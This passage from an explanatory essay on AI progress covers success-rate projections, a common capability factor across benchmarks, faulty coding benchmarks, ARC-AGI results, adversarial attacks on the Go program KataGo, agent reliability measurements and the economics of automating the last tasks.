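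| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 3.2 to 4.5 years | 78–91% |

These projections are a little higher than steady halving of the failure rate would give, because the researchers assumed that the odds of success change at a constant rate instead. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. The reported halving times imply that the odds grow by about 54% a year. At middling success rates, this growth reduces failures fairly slowly, but near 100% the failure rate falls almost as fast as the odds rise. At that pace, going from 90% to 99% would take about five and a half years.

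If the failure rate halves every two and a half years, a task with a 70% success rate in late 2025 reaches 91% at the start of 2030. Projecting growth in the odds of success instead gives 94%. By the start of 2035, the two methods give 97.8% and 99.3%. The data can't show which method is right, because the models' success rates were far below those levels. On tasks longer than about five minutes, they didn't reach even 80%.

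Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. They think progress could slow because companies have already multiplied the computing power they use many times over, chips are approaching physical limits, and better algorithms may be arriving less often. But the newest model in the study dates from August 2025, and the projection would be too low if a new method sped up progress, as reasoning models seem to have done in 2024.

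The study also reports that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. The researchers rightly put less weight on this figure, because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so a small rise in success corresponds to a very large increase in length.

### What the study can't show about separate tasks

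An average can rise smoothly even when individual tasks improve suddenly. Suppose a model succeeds every time on 60 of 100 tasks and never on the other 40, and its successor masters ten more. The average rises from 60% to 70%, as it would if the success rate on every task had risen by ten points. The quantization model produces smooth curves from sudden jumps in the same way. The MIT study had only five models answer each example, so it can't follow a single task closely from one generation of models to the next. Its evidence counts against waves of improvement that reach all tasks of a certain length together, but a bookkeeper could still find that a new model suddenly handles one of her tasks.

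The choice of tasks also limits the result. GPT-4's filter removed 37% of O\*NET's tasks, including the mainly physical ones. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, 69%, because the models only had to write about repairs. Legal work had the lowest, 50%. If models reached 97% on every task that passed the filter and could do none of the rest, they would succeed at about 61% of all O\*NET tasks. Many of the tasks that passed also have parts that aren't text.

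The filter may also make the models look more evenly capable than they are. It selected tasks that a language model had judged suitable for language models, which probably accounts for some of the similarity between occupations.

### One number for many tests

Results on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, also tend to rise together. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different types.

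Epoch AI used this agreement to build its Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. No model has taken every test, but the tests overlap. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their scores on B make it possible to compare A with C. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

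1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores on it rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores together.

The index's scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the index could mean exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

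*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point on the index comes from the assumptions of the model behind it, as with IQ. Going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Whether the index shows progress slowing therefore depends on the choice of scale, as it does with success and failure rates. The index is better for comparing AI models than for measuring how far they are from human level.

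### How much the single number explains

Researchers can test how well one number summarizes the scores by using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the pattern of results. For example, if students who do well in physics also do well in chemistry and biology, a single factor for science might explain most of their marks.

In several sets of AI results, a single factor explains most of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it explains 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds almost 70% in another collection, and possibly two smaller factors. In Epoch AI's data, the share is about half, after Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates. In human intelligence tests, one factor typically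 explains 40 to 60%.

Much of this could reflect the passage of time. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 on nearly every test, so scores on different tests rise together. Zhu (2026) checked this in *One Capability or Many?* using 96 model versions that had all taken the same 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every score, the factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 percentage points. But the factor remained the largest, so even among models released at about the same time, those that are good at one thing tend to be good at many others.

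Zhu then tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of paid work and software use from their scores on 11 other benchmarks. A single average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. This small gain disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fit the data less well.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that AI models' abilities are now less closely correlated. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a single factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models are becoming more specialized even as they improve overall.

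The later group had only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm the change. Two of the tests, school arithmetic and short programs, were also getting too easy for the best models. When all the models score above 90%, the small differences between them are largely luck, and luck on one test doesn't predict luck on another, so the correlation would have fallen even if the underlying abilities had stayed closely linked.

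### Why models can improve together and still be uneven

A strong common factor means that models better at one task are usually better at others, but a model can still be much worse at some tasks than at others. If every new model gains ten points in both mathematics and clock reading, the two scores will be perfectly correlated, even if clock reading always stays 40 points behind. The index's formula represents this gap as a difference in difficulty. If capability rises by 15 index points a year, models will reach a given score on one test two years later than on an equally steep test that is 30 index points easier.

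Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". The idea comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) summarizes. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by VentureBeat, gives a more extreme example, in which models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the same index reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

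Uneven abilities do less harm when users know where the weak spots are. If a user knows that all of an assistant's errors are in tax calculations, they can check those and trust the rest. They have to check everything if the errors could be anywhere, as with Bar-Hillel's smooth translations.

Programming is the usual example of an AI strength. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, writes that entry-level programmers have reason to worry about their jobs, while the effect on other work is much less clear. Yet in the MIT study, computer and mathematical occupations had a success rate of 56%, below the average of 60%. This is probably partly because the models had to answer in a single short text and couldn't run and correct their code, as programming assistants now do. The tasks were also among the longest in the study, averaging 20 hours. So how far ahead programming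 appears depends on what the models are allowed to do in the test.

The factor analyses also understate the unevenness, because they compare models only with one another. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale therefore can't rank people and models correctly on both tests. Models resemble one another partly because their makers use similar networks, text and training methods.

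Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to score. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from early 2025, observes that such tasks are also easier to automate, so what remains for people is increasingly hard to measure. It asks whether language models made one leap in judgment that developers have been applying to more and more problems, or whether their judgment is still improving. Benchmark scores could rise in either case. If there was only one leap, progress might stop at tasks such as raising a child or running a company until somebody makes another breakthrough. If judgment is still improving, AI could eventually do those tasks too.

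### One ability or many separate efforts

The same problem applies to the common factor, because benchmark scores would look much the same under two different explanations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes these as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

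AI abilities have sometimes improved one at a time and sometimes together. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they overtook specialized systems at one language task after another.

Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. After it removed the main factor from its data, the next largest pattern separated models that were good at operating software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models highest on this pattern were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the group named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on letting models carry out tasks by themselves, but this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the pattern was only borderline statistically significant,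 and it describes models up to late 2025.

### The dispute over practice environments

AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train models in large numbers of practice environments. Each one imitates a workplace tool, such as a web browser or spreadsheet, and includes tasks and an automatic way to score the results. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

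Dwarkesh Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending is a sign that models generalize poorly, because people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. He adds that there is little point in installing these skills beforehand if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. He makes the same argument about robots. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough, but developers still have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry.

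Patel's best example is a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many small tasks like this, which change from day to day. Employers value people for their ability to pick up such tasks without anyone building a training program for each one.

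Developers can afford to train common skills one at a time, but not the skills specific to one workplace that fill much of a working day, because too few people share the cost. If a training environment costs $1 million, a spreadsheet skill used by a million people costs $1 per user, while a skill for one laboratory's slides, needed by five people, costs $200,000 per user.

Patel considers the reply that building a skill into a model once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, and he agrees for browsers and other common tools. He also considers the argument that companies only need these methods to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the problem of learning. He points out that companies are also training models to make PowerPoint slides, which such a researcher wouldn't need to do.

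Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered the objection in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He granted that it was a puzzle why models need so much more training than people, but guessed that it wouldn't matter. He also thought it was a mistake to treat reinforcement learning as different from earlier training. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and didn't do well on other kinds of writing. Models began to generalize only with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. Amodei sees the same thing happening with reinforcement learning, which began with narrow tasks such as competition mathematics and is now spreading to many others.

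His comparison is encouraging but incomplete. The web already contained text about almost everything, and OpenAI could collect it cheaply. But somebody has to build each practice environment and find a way to score it, so covering a wide range of tasks costs much more. Patel also cites Toby Ord's estimate that companies would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to get a gain comparable to that from a new generation of GPT.

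The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Companies would have good reason to buy environments even if practice transferred well, because each one would improve many skills and be worth more. Their choice of environments is more informative. A company that expected broad transfer could pick a varied set of hard problems and ignore most office software, while one that expected little would buy copies of the programs its customers use. Companies seem to be buying these copies, but they could also be doing so to make their products reliable at the most common tasks, whatever they believe about transfer.

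Patel's two alternatives also leave out partial transfer. A model that has practiced with ten accounting programs might need a tenth as much practice with the eleventh. It wouldn't learn like a person, but the list of skills left to learn would still shrink faster than developers worked through it.

One of Patel's forecasts already looks too low. He expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, but Wiblin forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will reach that range by the end of 2026. That suggests models are becoming useful sooner than Patel expected, but companies could have made this happen by training models in the most valuable skills first.

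To test transfer directly, researchers would take two identical copies of a model, train one further on spreadsheets, and compare both on legal drafting and laboratory work that neither had been trained on. Outsiders can't make such a clean comparison with released models, because they don't know what those models were trained on. Epoch AI proposes giving released models an unusual test instead and checking whether the results follow the common factor. It acknowledges two difficulties: nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model, and people pay more attention to tests on which the best models do badly.

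Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can include in training. But if training on one task does little to improve performance on others, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. Models would then keep improving on all tasks only as long as investment in AI kept growing, and progress on the less profitable tasks would probably slow first.

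## Whether fixing known failures carries over to new ones

A fix for one failure may also remove others that nobody has noticed, or it may cover only the case that developers worked on. Test results give some idea of which happens more often. If most fixes covered only one case, scores would tend to rise more slowly near the top of a test, where mostly unusual cases are left. A system that had mastered one test would also do badly on the next, because few of its fixes would apply there.

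### From 5% to 98% in fourteen months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025. Scores have risen since then, with little sign of slowing near the top.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% |
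| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The two GPT-5 figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The score for Google's system, which coordinates AI agents, comes from AgentWiki, a less dependable source. That score is more than double the 19% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported Astra's score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

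The failure rate fell from about 95% to 52% in the first ten months and from 52% to 2.4% in the next four. The second drop was more than a full nine, which is a tenfold reduction in failures. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had expected less progress. In May 2026 they thought the best score at the end of the year would probably be between 60% and 80%, and they gave a score of 90% or more a chance of about 4%.

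Some of the jump came from repairs to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a new version in June corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If the old version would have marked correct solutions to all 19 as wrong, the highest possible score was about 62%, and Google's 48% was nearly four-fifths of that. This is the extreme case, since some of the faults may have been minor. Still, progress was probably smoother than the table suggests, and models in May were closer to completing the test than their scores showed.

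Memorized answers are another possible explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI was then using, along with their solutions. In a check that predates Astra, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. The difference isn't statistically significant, but memorization would have produced the opposite pattern.

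Models have improved more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many subjects, than on Tier 4. The best models scored under 10% when the exam came out, half a year before Tier 4, and by September 2026 the score on its text-only questions had reached 61.4%. Many of its questions depend on isolated facts, while better mathematical reasoning can help with many problems at once. That would explain the slower progress, though faulty questions could also be lowering the score, and two scores aren't enough to tell whether progress on the exam is slowing.

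Astra's success on Tier 4 didn't carry over to the next mathematics test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. But no person had solved any of the 68 by August 2026, so the drop from 98% to 3% is weak evidence of how far Astra is from human level.

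### Faulty questions and false ceilings

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real bug fixes. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. After fast early gains, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which investigated the slowdown.

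OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

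If no model can fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score is 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% cut the failure rate by about a quarter, from 25.1% to 19.1%, but it cut the gap to 83.6% by more than two-thirds, from 8.7 points to 2.7. The apparent diminishing returns may have been steady progress toward a limit that the test's designers created by accident.

However, the models' scores didn't reflect ability alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a detail that the model recalled from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. A model that scored 80.9% overall solved about 89% of the sound problems if 31 of its passes were on faulty ones, and about 97% if none were. Its failure rate on sound problems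 could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 11%, too wide a range to show whether progress had slowed.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. When it appeared in September 2025, the best model solved 23.3% of its public tasks, while the record on SWE-bench Verified was already about 75%. Skill on the older test had not fully carried over. Eight months later, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%.

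OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a team of engineers found them in 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. If 30% are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must get at least ten points of its score from broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Faulty tasks can therefore raise a score as well as limit it, so the fast climb on SWE-bench Pro is no easier to interpret than the slow one on Verified.

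### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are better evidence on whether skills carry over, because people can solve them without special training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the tests, wants every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Version 1 of ARC-AGI, released in 2019, consists of puzzles that show a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Programs had beaten people at games such as Go after practicing on enormous numbers of examples. Version 1 was meant to prevent this approach from working by giving every puzzle its own rule and only a handful of examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 913 teams entered a contest in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC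 of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, even as language models grew far larger.

Progress came from methods that let a system adapt during the test. In the 2024 contest, a program that trained further on each puzzle's examples scored 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%.

Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps. Reasoning models at first scored in the low single digits. The winner of that year's contest reached 24% with a small model, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

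The drop from about 76% to almost nothing may be mostly due to the harder puzzles taking more steps, rather than a complete failure to carry skills over. People take about 30 seconds on an easy (version 1) puzzle and 300 on a hard (version 2) puzzle. Suppose each hard puzzle is like ten easy ones in a row, and one mistake ruins the answer. A system that solves 75.7% of the easy puzzles would then solve 0.757^10, or about 6%, of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the hard puzzles. By the same calculation, that would require 97.4% on the easy ones, and it scored 98%. The match is partly luck, since the puzzles don't divide into ten equal steps. Still, one steadily improving skill could produce both the collapse and the fast recovery.

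The foundation suspects that some of the recovery came from training on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. New puzzles would then be close to ones the model had practiced. While solving an ARC-AGI puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though nobody had told it which colors the numbers stood for. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

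### Learning a game without instructions

Version 3 appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid and has a few possible actions, but has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The foundation made its 110 private games different from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so an average person wouldn't finish them all.

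The scoring also makes weak performances look weaker. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, finishing only the first one as efficiently as the person earns 1/15 of the points, or 6.7%. A system that did this in four of the 55 games used for testing commercial models, and failed at everything else, would score about 0.5%.

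Some of the early failures seem to have come from not keeping track of what had been tried. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) tested a simple search program on six preview games. The program had no training, but it kept a map of the situations it had reached and chose which actions to try next. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time.

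The foundation also hired researchers to help language models play by building harnesses, software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. The researchers developed their harnesses on three games and then tested them on the rest of the public set. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concludes that help designed around known games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But neither game was among the original three, so the help apparently did carry over sometimes, though unpredictably.

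ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. It scored 96.7% with that second harness even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

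The fair comparison between the models is Astra's 62.7% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

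The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. At maximum effort with the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

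Recovery has become faster with each version:

| Version | Launch | Score at or soon after launch | Later score | Time between launch and later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | About 20% | 75.7% | About five years |
| 2 | March 2025 | Low single digits | 77.1% | 11 months |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% | Under six months |

We should see this trend if each new generation of models has more general ability to apply to an unfamiliar test. But rising spending or training on invented games that resemble the real ones could also produce it. The private games limit such training but can't rule it out.

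The low starting scores are weaker evidence against transfer than they look, because the designers search for tasks that current models can't do. If they succeed, a new version starts near zero however much the models have improved elsewhere. The low scores do show that in March 2026 designers could still find tasks that ordinary people could do on first sight and the best models could not. This is compatible with the common factor across benchmarks, because tasks chosen for the models' weaknesses are a small and unusual sample of all tasks. The models did far better on the workplace tasks in the MIT study, which weren't chosen to be hard for them.

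ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do, and the foundation is now working out how to test open-ended innovation.

### Patching a Go program

Go offers a cleaner test of fixes, because researchers could attack a program, wait for its developer to repair it, and attack it again. The program, KataGo, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

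The attacking program won without playing Go well. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. Searching more positions didn't eliminate the weakness, since the attack could still work when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the technique and used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

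KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested the repaired December 2023 version. They adjusted an older attacker until it found another way to use the ring, and it won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. They also found a different kind of attack, which led KataGo to give away two stones. The developer added examples of both new attacks to the training in February 2024. Another attacker then used a larger, oblong ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

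The researchers tried two other defenses. In one, they trained KataGo against a new attacker, then trained another attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for many rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. Newly trained attackers still beat KataGo in both cases.

The repairs carried over to some extent. They protected KataGo against attacks it had trained on and probably made new ones harder to find, since the attackers' win rate fell from over 97% to 65% and then 56%, although the settings differed. But KataGo learned only about rings of stones like those in its training examples, whereas a human player who lost one such game would learn that any surrounded ring is in danger. Each entry in Cyc was similarly limited to its own case.

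These programs are now outdated, and they learned only from Go. The attackers were also looking for weaknesses that ordinary opponents seldom find, and KataGo remained superhuman against everyone else. Failures this rare would hardly matter for work such as summarizing meetings, but they would matter a great deal in fraud detection or computer security, where people profit from finding a case that the last fix missed. Driving falls in between, since nobody is trying to make Waymo's cars fail around school buses, yet violations continued after the software update.

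### The same task, five times

A language model can fail at a task it has already done correctly, even when nobody is trying to trick it. GPT-5 Pro solved six FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four of those problems were the same in both. This inconsistency makes it harder to tell whether developers have fixed a failure. If a model gets a task right half the time, it has an even chance of passing a single test after a change that had no effect.

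In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured how common this is. They tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made some tools fail on purpose.

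To measure consistency, they calculated (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but very different consistency. Suppose one model always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success at every task. If the second model attempts each task five times, it will fail at least once on about two-thirds of them, so its users can't simply learn which tasks to do themselves.

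Accuracy rose quickly over the two years, while overall reliability improved a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on GAIA*, part of the study's online results, lists one model with 20% accuracy and 0.70 consistency, and another with 71.5% accuracy and 0.67 consistency. These accuracy figures match the ones AI Productivity gives for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.5. The newer GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 consistency, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent*.

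This is less serious than it sounds, since GPT-4 Turbo was consistent largely because it failed at most tasks every time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five becomes less consistent on that task, even though it has improved. Consistency is a more informative measure for models that already do well, because they can't score highly on it just by always failing.

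Two recent OpenAI models show a more favorable trend on τ-bench, based on figures from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 87% | 100% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On these tasks, the failure rate fell by nearly half, from 39.7% to 20.5%. The gap between overall reliability and a perfect score shrank almost as much, by about two-fifths, but the gap for consistency shrank by only a sixth. With 26 tasks, a few lucky results could change any of these figures.

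Rewording a request is the most direct test of whether a skill carries over, since only the phrasing changes. Most models still performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The newest models generally did somewhat better, and GPT-5.5's performance on the airline tasks didn't drop. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

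In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they could be wrong about the importance of the gap. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think each additional nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) will be as hard to gain as the last. They also concede that unpredictable failures might stop mattering once they are rare enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% success, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

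Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods will make agents better across the board or whether each weakness will need its own painstaking work. The results so far suggest that weaknesses will need separate work. Recent models are much better at judging how likely they are to be right on average, and they break fewer rules, but they have improved little at giving the same result twice. On the GAIA benchmark, they are also no better at telling which of their own answers are wrong. The researchers suspect that companies trained their models specifically for the qualities that improved, but they can't confirm this from outside.

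## How the last unautomated tasks limit output and AI research

If each remaining weakness needs its own painstaking work, progress will depend on whether that work is worth paying for. The last tasks may cost the most to automate, but they may also be the most valuable to automate, because every task that people still do can delay the others.

If machines do a share *f* of a process instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the process takes 1 − *f* times as long as before, so it runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

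| Share automated | Speed-up | Extra speed from automating one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 11% |
| 98% | 50 times | 100% |
| 99% | 100 times | No limit |

Raising the share of automated tasks from 98% to 99% doubles the speed of the whole process, even though it looks no bigger on a checklist than going from 50% to 51%.

Rising costs therefore don't have to stop progress. Suppose each tenfold cut in the remaining human work costs ten times as much as the last. Automating 90% of the work makes the process 10 times as fast as it was originally, automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast, and automating 99.9% makes it 1,000 times as fast. Each cut adds ten times as much speed as the last, so if customers pay in proportion to speed, it is as good an investment as the one before. If each cut instead costs 100 times as much as the last, investors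 will eventually stop funding them.

Customers also have to want the extra output. A law firm that can draft contracts 100 times as fast won't have 100 times as many clients. The firm may be able to hire more people for the remaining tasks, though, so a task limits output most when it can't be divided among more workers.

### Weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of dependence in production. He named his model after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. If a firm does nine tasks perfectly and a tenth at half quality, the product has half its full value, and perfecting the tenth task adds the other half. If the firm does all ten at half quality, the product has about a thousandth of its full value, and perfecting one task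 adds only another thousandth.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider what happens when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker can concentrate on the others. Suppose a worker divides the week equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task and does it just as well as the worker did, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. The product is then worth (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, times as much. When the machine takes over a second task, the product is worth four times its original value.

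Once the machine has taken over three of the four tasks, the worker spends the whole week on the last one and does it four times as well as at the start. A machine that only matched the worker's original quality on that task would cut the product's value by three-quarters, so to be worth using, it has to do the task better than a person who does nothing else.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, and that indices overstate worker displacement when they add up the risk to each task separately. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, so adoption can jump even if the machines improve smoothly.

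Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole economy. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of all the others can't raise output beyond what the scarcest task allows. Suppose machines could do an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changed. Output would then be multiplied by

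(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the equation is the same as the speed-up formula. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which gives much smaller gains.

| Share of costs with unlimited automation | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
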